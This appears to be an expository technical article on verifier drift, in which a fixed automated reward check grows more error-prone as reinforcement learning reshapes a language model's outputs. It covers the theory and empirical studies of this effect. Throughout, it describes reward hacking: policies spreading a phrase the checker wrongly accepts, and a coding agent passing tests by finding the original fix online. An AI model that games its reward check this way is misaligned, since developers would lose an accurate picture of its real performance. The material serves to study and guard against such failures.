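# Verifier drift: whether a reward check stays valid as the model trained on it changes

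## What a reward check is, and how it can become wrong without changing

Verifier drift is a change in how often an automatic reward check errs while the check stays the same. It arises in reinforcement learning for language models, where a program or a second model scores a language model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually test the check on the model's outputs before training starts. Training then changes what the model produces. A check that wrongly accepted 3% of bad answers in the original test may accept 30%, or 1%, hundreds of training steps later.

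### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The base policy is the model before the reinforcement learning in question begins, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at a given training step.

In each training step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems, and the policy writes several outputs for each. A verifier, meaning anything that turns an output into a reward, gives each output a number called the verifier reward. An update rule then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. The next step samples from the adjusted policy, and a run may repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. An on-policy sample is an output drawn from the policy as it stands at the checkpoint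 under study. When the verifier is a program that compares answers with a key or runs tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A common update rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and gives output $i$ the advantage

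$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the accepted output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected output gets about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the group's average, so the rewards don't push the policy in any direction. When a policy passes a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 all pass or all fail is $p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$. That almost never happens at $p=0.5$ but happens 44% of the time at $p=0.95$. The formula comes from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which reports a training run that discarded between 35% and 49% of the groups its answer checkers had scored.

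Many runs also subtract a penalty that grows with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from a reference policy, often the base policy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the trained policy and the base policy give every output the same probability, and researchers often use it to measure how much training has changed the policy.

### Kinds of verifier

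An answer checker extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a reference answer. A test suite runs the policy's program against unit tests, which check that a given input yields the expected result. A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs and is usually trained on comparisons between outputs to the same question. A rubric judge is a language model that scores an output against a written list of criteria. Process reward models score individual reasoning steps, while the other kinds mostly score the finished output. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can also serve as a verifier.

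*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests, rubrics and reward models as proxies, meaning computable approximations of what a person wants. The true reward is the score the designer intends. It is usually impractical to compute for every output, which is why a proxy is needed. Researchers estimate the true reward with a reference grader that they keep out of training. This grader can be a stronger model, a panel, an exact program or a human.

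A proxy can err in two ways. A false negative is a good output that the verifier rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer checker that rejects 12/36 because the key reads 1/3. A false positive is a bad output that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes every available test but fails on an input the tests leave out. False negatives mislead the update by penalising correct behaviour, and false positives by reinforcing incorrect behaviour.

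What counts as an error depends on the choice of true reward, so an error rate means little until someone has made that choice. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the designer cares about the answer and a false positive if the designer cares about the reasoning.

### Error rates at a checkpoint

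Write $\pi_t$ for the policy at checkpoint $t$, $V(x,y)$ for the verdict on output $y$ to prompt $x$ (1 for accept, 0 for reject), and $r^*(x,y)$ for the true reward, also 0 or 1. Prompts come from a fixed distribution $D$. The false positive rate and the false negative rate at checkpoint $t$ are

$$\mathrm{FPR}_t = P\big(V(x,y)=1 \mid r^*(x,y)=0\big), \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_t = P\big(V(x,y)=0 \mid r^*(x,y)=1\big),$$

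with $x \sim D$ and $y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)$ in both cases. Verifier drift is a change in $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ or $\mathrm{FNR}_t$ as $t$ grows, while $V$ and $D$ stay fixed. There is no $t$ in $V$. The time-dependence enters only through the policy that supplies the outputs, so "this checker has a false positive rate of 3%" is an incomplete statement until it names that policy.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. The base policy gives 1,000 answers, 500 of them wrong. Ten of the wrong answers contain a certain phrase. The verifier accepts every correct answer, every answer with the phrase, and 1% of the other wrong answers. At a later checkpoint, the policy answers the same prompts and gives 400 wrong answers, 300 of them with the phrase.

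| | Base policy | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 600 |
| Wrong answers with the phrase | 10 | 300 |
| Other wrong answers | 490 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | about 15 | 301 |
| False positive rate | about 3% | about 75% |
| Mean verifier reward | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The verifier still gives each output the same verdict. Rerunning it on the base policy's 1,000 answers would still give a false positive rate of 3%. At both checkpoints, it accepts 100% of wrong answers that contain the phrase and 1% of those that don't. But the share of wrong answers containing the phrase grew from 2% to 75%, which raised the overall false positive rate. Someone who watched only the verifier reward would think the policy had improved by 39 points, when it had improved by 10.

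Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the same observation in terms of sets. For each prompt, a fixed verifier divides the possible responses into correct ones, wrongly accepted ones and rejected ones. Training changes how often the policy samples from each set, but not which responses belong to it. They track the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. In the example, it rises from about 3% to about 33%. The false positive rate is instead the fraction of wrong responses that are accepted, and the two can differ widely, as they do here at the later checkpoint.

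Many verifiers return a graded score, for which acceptance and rejection have no direct meaning. There the usual summary is the reward gap, verifier reward minus true reward, averaged over the outputs of one checkpoint. With pass/fail verdicts and true accuracy $a_t$, it equals

$$(1-a_t)\,\mathrm{FPR}_t - a_t\,\mathrm{FNR}_t,$$

and in the example it goes from 0.015 to 0.30. Because accuracy also appears in the formula, the gap can move while both error rates stay put, and false positives can cancel false negatives within it.

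How often drift occurs is an empirical question. The Qwen Team asserts that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy grows more capable. Some training runs suggest otherwise. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, reports a reward gap that stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 over all 100 steps of training a small model. The run was short, but it shows that a policy can change without making the verifier less accurate.

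### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The example depends on an error whose cause the policy can reproduce, but not all errors have such a cause. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random when, given the true reward, it is independent of both the prompt and the output, as if someone flipped a small fraction of the verdicts at random. The rate of such errors stays constant through training, whatever the policy writes. If the 3% in the example had been random, the verifier would have accepted about 12 of the later checkpoint's 400 wrong answers, and the mean verifier reward would have been 0.61, close to the true mean.

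A systematic error depends on the content of the prompt and the output, such as a format, a keyword, or an answer numerically close to the right one. Its rate can change because the policy may learn to produce or avoid the outputs that trigger it. This change can be an improvement. If the check rejects correct answers written as 12/36, the policy can learn to write 1/3 instead, which lowers the false negative rate.

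Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The false positive in the example is exploitable. Its trigger phrase appears in 10 of 1,000 answers, so if it is spread evenly over the prompts, about one group of 16 in seven contains it. When most other answers in such a group fail, GRPO gives the wrong answer a large positive advantage. A trigger that the policy never writes does no harm in training, even if it is obvious to someone auditing the verifier by hand. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies weak unit tests as persistent errors attached to particular tasks, rather than as random flips. Such errors are systematic, but whether they are exploitable depends on which wrong programs the policy tends to write.

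### Version changes, wrong rubrics and reward hacking

Verifier drift, in which the trained model's outputs change while the verifier stays fixed, is easy to confuse with a change to the verifier itself. Many judges are commercial models accessed through an interface, and the provider may replace them without notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a swap between two adjacent versions of one judge, with the same prompts and threshold. The new version gave 93% of research proposals the same score. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), changing an AI reviewer's model version lowered its acceptance rate on identical papers by more than 50 percentage points. Neither case is drift, because the verifier changed while the outputs it judged stayed the same.

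*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes telling the two apart by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items at regular intervals and tracking the difference between its scores and the labels. Because the items never change, only a change in the judge can move that difference, apart from sampling noise. A fixed set therefore cannot reveal drift in a verifier that has stayed the same. To detect that drift, somebody has to draw new outputs from the current policy and grade them. Re-validation means measuring a verifier's error again on new outputs to decide whether it may still be used. A refresh is a deliberate change to the verifier after training has begun, made by retraining it, recalibrating it or rewriting its rubric. Because a refresh is also a version change, error rates measured before it do not carry over.

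A rubric may also have been wrong from the start. Suppose a rubric for medical answers awards points for every treatment mentioned, but the designer wanted the right treatment. A flawless judge would apply this rubric correctly and still reward wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi separate such misspecification from verifier error because a better judge repairs only the error. Misspecification exists at step zero, so it is not itself drift, but it can lead to drift. A later checkpoint may constantly list treatments at random even if the base policy seldom did. A reference grader that uses the same rubric will miss this problem because the mistake is in the rubric.

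Reward hacking refers to what the policy does. Moya and colleagues use the 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher expected proxy reward has the lower expected true reward. The two checkpoints in the worked example are not such a pair, because accuracy rose. Most people would still call the spread of the phrase a hack. The Qwen Team uses the term in a way closer to theirs, treating hacking as a special case of false positives, in which a coding agent passes the tests by, for example, finding the original fix on the internet.

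Hacking can cause drift, as when the phrase spreads, or result from it. For example, a policy that learns to write longer answers for good reasons may start producing outputs on which the verifier errs more often, and training then reinforces those errors. Drift can also occur without hacking. Suppose a base policy makes 480 blatant mistakes, of which the verifier accepts 1%, and 20 subtle ones, of which it accepts half. The false positive rate is about 3%. If training removes 450 of the blatant mistakes and none of the subtle ones, the rate rises to about 21%, because more of the remaining mistakes are hard to catch. The number of wrong acceptances still falls, from about 15 to about 10.

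### Names for the problem

"Verifier drift" is not yet a settled term, and the closest existing term, "judge drift", has two incompatible meanings. Li uses it for a judge whose scoring has changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement with human evaluators because the cases it scores have changed. Their definition is close to the one here, but they are writing about deployed chatbots, where the changes come from users and application policies. In training, the verifier's own scores drive the change. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which studies image models, describes a frozen verifier that "grows stale" and measures staleness by how well the verifier's ranking of current outputs matches an outside panel's.

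Most of the relevant work appears under other names. Research on reward models trained on human preferences usually uses "reward overoptimisation", which refers to the outcome, a verifier reward that climbs while the true reward stalls or falls. "Distribution shift" refers to the cause. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects the two by treating overoptimisation as the result of training a reward model on the initial policy's outputs and then using it to score a policy that moves steadily away from the initial one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also classifies the problem as distribution shift. In robotics, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that when a learned verifier replaces human judges, how much is lost depends on how far the verifier's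 training data are from the data it later has to score.

Gupta and Joshi's term, "non-stationary" verifier error, is the closest to the definition used here because it refers to the error rates themselves. They consider it established for learned and self-generated verifiers but still a hypothesis for checkers that use a reference answer. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, had already said that an old reward model might not be sufficient to supervise the current policy, and it tested retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs.

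## Theory: why a check that passed on the base model can fail later

When a verifier is validated on the base model's outputs, each error counts in proportion to how often the model writes that output. Training then favours high-scoring outputs, so it makes those the verifier overrates more likely, including ones too rare to appear in any validation set. Theory can predict how fast this happens, which errors it affects and when it is harmless.

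### The policy that training aims at

Fix one prompt. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the base policy gives output $y$, and $V(y)$ for the verifier's score. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\mu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[V(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The optimisation pressure $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty's weight. The best policy stays close to the base policy when $\beta$ is small, but as $\beta$ grows, the score comes to matter far more than the distance from the base policy.

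This problem has an exact solution, and Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a short proof. Define

$$\pi_V(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta V(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta V(y)}.$$

Solving for $V(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_V)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\mu$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\mu=\pi_V$, so $\pi_V$ is the unique best policy. It is called an exponential tilt of the base policy.

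For any two outputs, the tilt gives

$$\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi_V(y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}\;e^{\beta\,(V(y)-V(y'))}.$$

If one output scores $\gamma$ higher than another, its probability relative to the other therefore grows by a factor of $e^{\beta\gamma}$, whatever their true rewards. This factor is about 22,000 when $\beta\gamma=10$.

### A rare error that validation misses

Dandapanthula and colleagues apply the tilt to a deliberately simple case. There is one good output, with true reward 0 and score 0. There are also $K$ bad outputs, each with true reward −1, to which the verifier mistakenly gives the score $\gamma>0$. The base policy writes a bad output with total probability $\varepsilon$. After training, the share of bad outputs is

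$$\frac{\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}{\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma} + 1-\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon=0.001$, a validation set of 500 base-policy samples has a $0.999^{500}\approx0.61$ chance of containing no bad output, so the verifier looks perfect more often than not. The table shows the effect of subsequent training.

| $\beta\gamma$ | Share of bad outputs | KL divergence from the base policy, in nats |
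|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 52% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 6.4 |

In this model, every bad output is overrated from the start, so the drift is in the reward gap, which grows from $0.001(1+\gamma)$ to about $0.96(1+\gamma)$ at $\beta\gamma=10$.

A larger validation set gives little protection. Bad outputs make up half of all outputs once $\beta\gamma$ reaches $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 6.9 when the error's probability $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Making the error a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the $\beta\gamma$ at which this happens, but a developer then needs about 3 million samples instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

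The margin $\gamma$ matters as much as the rarity. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a wrongly accepted answer the same score as a correct one, so $\gamma=0$ between them and the tilt preserves their ratio. Suppose the base policy's answers to a question are 50% correct, 0.1% wrong but accepted, and 49.9% wrong and rejected. At $\beta=10$, the policy is correct 99.8% of the time, even though the verifier has drifted about as far as it can. Its false positive rate has risen from 0.2% to 98%, because almost all the remaining wrong answers are ones it accepts.

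On a very hard question, the same arithmetic can favor a wrong answer. If the base policy produces the correct answer once in 100,000 attempts and the wrongly accepted one once in 1,000, the wrong answer remains 100 times as common as the correct one and makes up 95% of outputs at $\beta=10$. A pass/fail verifier is therefore most dangerous on prompts where the policy is more likely to produce a wrongly accepted answer than a correct one. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so behavior learned on hard prompts may spread to easy ones.

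### How many labels it takes to find the error

Developers often collect some expert labels and correct the verifier before training against it. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs they should label. Let $\rho$ be the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labelling, $r^*$ the true reward and $\hat V$ the corrected verifier. Judge a policy by $W(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[r^*]-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_0)$, the training objective with the true reward in place of the score. The loss from training on $\hat V$ instead of $r^*$ then obeys

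$$W(\pi_{r^*}) - W(\pi_{\hat V}) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C(\rho)\; \mathrm{Var}_\rho\big(r^*-\hat V\big).$$

The variance is the recalibration error, which measures how much the corrected verifier's error still varies across outputs drawn from $\rho$. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio of any output's probability after training to its probability under $\rho$, taken over the tilts for $\hat V$, for $r^*$ and for every weighted average of the two.

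In the example, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=10$, suppose the developer labels 500 base-policy outputs, sees no bad ones, and leaves the verifier unchanged. Its recalibration error under the base policy is only 0.004, but the coverage factor is about 957, so the bound is 19. The actual loss is 1.6, so the bound is loose, but it correctly shows that the loss can be large despite a tiny validation error because coverage is poor.

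A second result counts labels. It assumes that labelling an output corrects the verifier on that output alone, and that there is enough optimisation pressure to expose the errors. If the developer samples from the base policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a harmful share of bad outputs survives whenever the number of labels $n$ satisfies

$$n \le \frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\log\frac{K}{8\log(1/\delta)}.$$

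With the paper's alternative, envelope sampling, the labels reach every bad output with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$n \ge 2(K+1)\log\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

The number of labels needed grows like $\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\log K$ with base-policy sampling and $K\log K$ with envelope sampling, and no sampling distribution can improve on $K\log K$ by more than a constant factor. For 100 bad outputs with total probability 0.001 and $\delta=0.05$, base-policy sampling fails with up to about 71,000 labels, while envelope sampling succeeds with about 1,500. At $\beta\gamma=10$, the base-policy failure leaves at least 73% of the trained policy's outputs bad, and missing even one of the 100 bad outputs would leave 18% bad.

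Envelope sampling starts with many rewards close to the current verifier's scores, and the policy that training on each would produce. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any of those policies assigns, then rescales these values to sum to 1. Outputs that training could plausibly make common therefore appear often in the sample, even if the base policy hardly ever produces them. The method relies on the true reward being close to the verifier's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually can't check this.

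A simpler method is to train against the uncorrected verifier and label the resulting policy's outputs. This works in the example because that policy writes mostly overrated outputs. It fails when the verifier underrates good outputs that the base policy often writes, because training drives the policy away from those outputs and its samples no longer contain the error. Envelope samples include both overrated and underrated outputs. The paper's experiments on clinical notes and flattery agree with this analysis.

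The assumption about repair makes the label counts pessimistic, because someone who sees one bad output may rewrite the rubric so that it catches all hundred. But someone still has to find the first bad output, which takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels on average when the samples come from the base policy.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

The tilt argument concerns errors attached to particular outputs. For random errors, whose rates stay constant whatever the policy writes, the prediction is much milder. The average reward of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by

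$$J = (1-\mathrm{FNR}) - \mathrm{FPR} = 1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR},$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A verifier with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% has $J=0.7$, and a coin flip has $J=0$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt badly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplest model,

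$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. If $J>0$, bad answers become rarer from any such starting point and eventually vanish, so noise affects only how long this takes. If $J=0$, the rewards don't push the share of bad answers up or down. If $J<0$, the verifier accepts bad answers more often than good ones, and bad answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise, accuracy rose with positive $J$ and fell with negative $J$.

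Two verifiers with the same $J$ can train a policy at different speeds, because false positives and false negatives change $\sigma(p)$ differently. At $J=0.3$, a policy that is wrong 90% of the time learns more slowly from a verifier with a 60% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, at about 70% of the speed it would have with the rates swapped. Once the policy is wrong only 10% of the time, it learns faster with the higher false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi's experiments match the early-stage prediction. At $J=0.3$, the final scores were 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives. The model trained without noise scored 20.8, so even it still failed most problems.

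A KL penalty weakens the reassurance somewhat. Random errors shrink the average reward difference between good and bad answers from 1 to $J$, which in the tilt formula has the same effect as lowering the pressure from $\beta$ to $\beta J$. At $\beta=5$, a policy that starts out wrong half the time ends up wrong 0.7% of the time with a perfect verifier and 7.6% of the time with $J=0.5$. Longer training won't remove that gap, but 7.6% is still far below the initial 50%.

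The prediction of slow learning without collapse assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of being accepted. That assumption fails in the earlier worked example, where a phrase spreads through the wrong answers and $J$ falls from 0.97 to 0.25. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to vary over time, and their equation then gives the direction of learning at each moment, but not how $J$ will change. If all the policy's wrong answers contained the phrase, the verifier would accept everything, $J$ would be 0, and learning would stop while the policy was still producing those wrong answers.

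### Correlation measured on the base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. It calls a verifier's score a correlated proxy if the score correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's outputs. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulator rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked a motorway slip road, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while everyone behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

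They also prove a lower bound on the true reward. For a language model that writes one complete output per prompt, it reads

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*]}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \frac1c\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]}{\sigma_V} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{r^*}$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the score under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence, like KL, measures how far the policy has moved. The guaranteed improvement is the rise in score minus a penalty, which is larger when the policy has moved further or the correlation is weaker.

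An invented example shows how a high correlation can fail. Half of the base policy's outputs have true reward 1 and score 1, 49.9% have true reward 0 and score 0, and the remaining 0.1% have true reward −1 but score 3. The correlation between true reward and score is 0.97.

| Pressure $\beta$ | Share of overrated outputs | Mean score | Mean true reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
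| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.84 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 85% | 2.71 | −0.71 | −0.73 |

The true reward improves at first and then falls below its starting value, while the score rises throughout. The bound follows the true reward closely here, but a developer would struggle to use it, because a sample of 500 base-policy outputs will probably include none of the overrated ones. In that case, score and true reward agree exactly across the sample, so the developer will estimate a correlation of 1. The penalty in the formula then becomes zero, and the bound wrongly guarantees that every gain in score is a real gain.

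Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising $\chi^2$ divergence instead of KL divergence. Both depend on the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy, but KL averages the logarithm of this ratio while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself. At $\beta=4$, the overrated outputs are 854 times as common as in the base policy, which adds about 6 to the KL divergence and about 730 to the $\chi^2$ divergence. In their language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL and $\chi^2$ penalties gave 16.81 and 16.94, so using a penalty mattered much more than which of the two they used.

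### When small movements are enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL divergence does not limit how much a policy can gain from a verifier's errors if those errors are heavy-tailed. The paper treats the score as the true reward plus an error, and considers how often the base policy's outputs have very large errors. As $t$ grows, the chance of an error above $t$ falls at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

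The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the base policy except that it writes outputs scoring above some huge value $t$ with probability $m/t$. These raise the average score by about $m$ or more. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{m}{t}\,\log\frac{m/t}{P(V>t)},$$

where $P(V>t)$ is their probability under the base policy. Suppose this probability is $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and take $m=1$ and $t=1{,}000$. The policy then writes one-in-a-billion outputs once in a thousand attempts, at a cost of 0.013 nats. With $m=10$ and $t$ equal to a million, the average gain is ten times larger and the cost drops to 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, $P(V>t)=e^{-t}$, even the smaller gain would cost about 1 nat. With heavy tails, then, the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero, and the true reward need not improve at all.

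This establishes that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. Such policies can't exist when the score is bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to a pass/fail checker. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed overall. They searched for token sequences that one of the models would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the base policy and gain less than 0.03 in score.

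Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, though. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound. They think independence fails in practice, and the assumption is hard to relax. For example, a verifier might score excellent and terrible outputs exactly right but make large, unbiased errors on middling ones. Selecting for ever higher scores would then mostly find middling outputs whose errors raised their scores, so quality would stop improving. The rare-bad-output model also has bounded errors, and it fails because they fall precisely on the bad outputs.

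### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Some wrong scores have no effect on training. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, a verifier that gives every bad output 0.2 and every good output 0.9 produces the same advantages as one that gives 0 and 1. To understand how other errors affect training, we need to look at how the policy changes over time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a simplified policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and fixed features for each output.

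They find that an overrated output is usually harmless if its score stays below the initial policy's average. If the average is 0.5 and nonsense gets 0.3 instead of 0, training still makes nonsense rarer. An exception is an output whose features closely resemble those of high-scoring outputs, because training that makes those outputs more likely also makes similar ones more likely.

A verifier error can even speed up learning. Suppose the best output has true reward 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, all others have −1, and the policy initially writes the mediocre output far more often than the best. At each moment, an output's effect on the policy depends on its current probability multiplied by its advantage. The mediocre output's probability therefore rises first, which lowers the best output's probability and can stall learning for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be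 arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. A verifier that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 prevents this delay.

They saw something similar when they trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be starting the response with a verb. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. The same mechanism makes another kind of scoring error harmful, because a bad output with a middling score can stall learning even though it never scores highest.

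Checking how a verifier ranks outputs or policies is therefore an incomplete test. Shang and colleagues point out that an error can slow training even if it preserves the order of policies, and can be harmless even if it changes that order. Their theory only partly predicts what happens in practice. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors their analysis marks as harmless. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would give the largest improvement, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4.

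Shang and colleagues show that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one for a given length of time produces nearly the same policy. This is compatible with the tilt argument, because the tilt is the best policy for a given pressure, however long training takes to reach it, while their result describes the policy after a fixed period. Their guarantee also weakens quickly as that period grows. With feature vectors of length 1, each additional unit of training time reduces the permitted starting probability by a factor of about 22,000. A loophole that is harmless in a short run can therefore do serious damage in a longer one.

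### Which errors a policy can reach

In real training, the policy can also miss a loophole because it learns only from outputs it samples. A run with 100,000 groups of 16 draws 1.6 million outputs. If the policy didn't change, a loophole with a one-in-a-thousand probability would appear about 1,600 times, while one with a one-in-ten-million probability would have only a 15% chance of appearing. In Rad and colleagues' equations, an answer whose probability is zero stays at zero.

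But the policy does change, and it may later produce outputs that it wouldn't have produced at the start. If training rewards polite openings, for example, it may also make other openings more likely, including one that the judge wrongly rewards. Whether this happens depends on which outputs the network treats as similar, and samples from the base policy don't reveal that. There is also no general theory yet that predicts it. Gupta and Joshi point out that the analysis of random errors has no counterpart for exploitable errors under GRPO-style updates. Researchers have to grade outputs from policies that training has already changed, or from stronger models, to find out which of a verifier's errors a policy will trigger.

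## Fixed verifiers tested on a series of stronger models

The easiest way to look for verifier errors that base-policy samples don't reveal is to use outputs from models that are already stronger. A researcher keeps one verifier fixed, gives it answers to the same questions from a series of weaker and stronger models, and compares its verdicts with known correct answers. In the earlier notation, separate models $G_1, G_2, \dots$ replace the checkpoints $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$. Nobody trains a policy against the verifier, so any change in its error rate comes from differences between the models' outputs.

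### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers, giving 225 pairings. Each model generated 64 responses to each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. The verifier saw a question and a response but no reference answer. It wrote out its reasoning, then judged the response correct or incorrect.

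On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B (its true negative rate). Its false positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers 0, the average reward for Qwen3-32B's correct answers could exceed the average for its wrong ones by at most 0.17. Nearly all the verifiers accepted more wrong answers as the generator improved, in all three subject areas. They also accepted more correct answers.

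Stronger models tend to fail on harder questions, which could have distorted the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and drew one wrong answer per question from each generator. Because the questions were the same, the wrong answers themselves must have become harder to reject. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in stronger generators' answers. In the answers the researchers read, a strong model typically made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. This shift from blatant to subtle mistakes can cause drift without any reward hacking. Two verifiers that wrote extended reasoning also caught fewer errors from stronger models than from weaker ones.

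The 51-point drop may still be somewhat exaggerated. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share blind spots. Wrong answer keys could also contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer is marked as a mistake, and a verifier that accepts it is recorded as giving a false positive. Such questions almost always pass the filter, since every model appears to fail them. But wrong keys are an implausible explanation for the whole drop, because about half of the filtered questions would need to have them.

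Question difficulty had a different effect. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a question, and found that verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder questions but showed no consistent trend in catching wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi give the false negative rates as 49.0% in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% in the easiest, with GPT-4o as the verifier. The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 was for a different verifier. Harder questions probably lead to more wrongful rejections because a verifier without a reference answer often solves the question itself and compares the two answers. On hard questions, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

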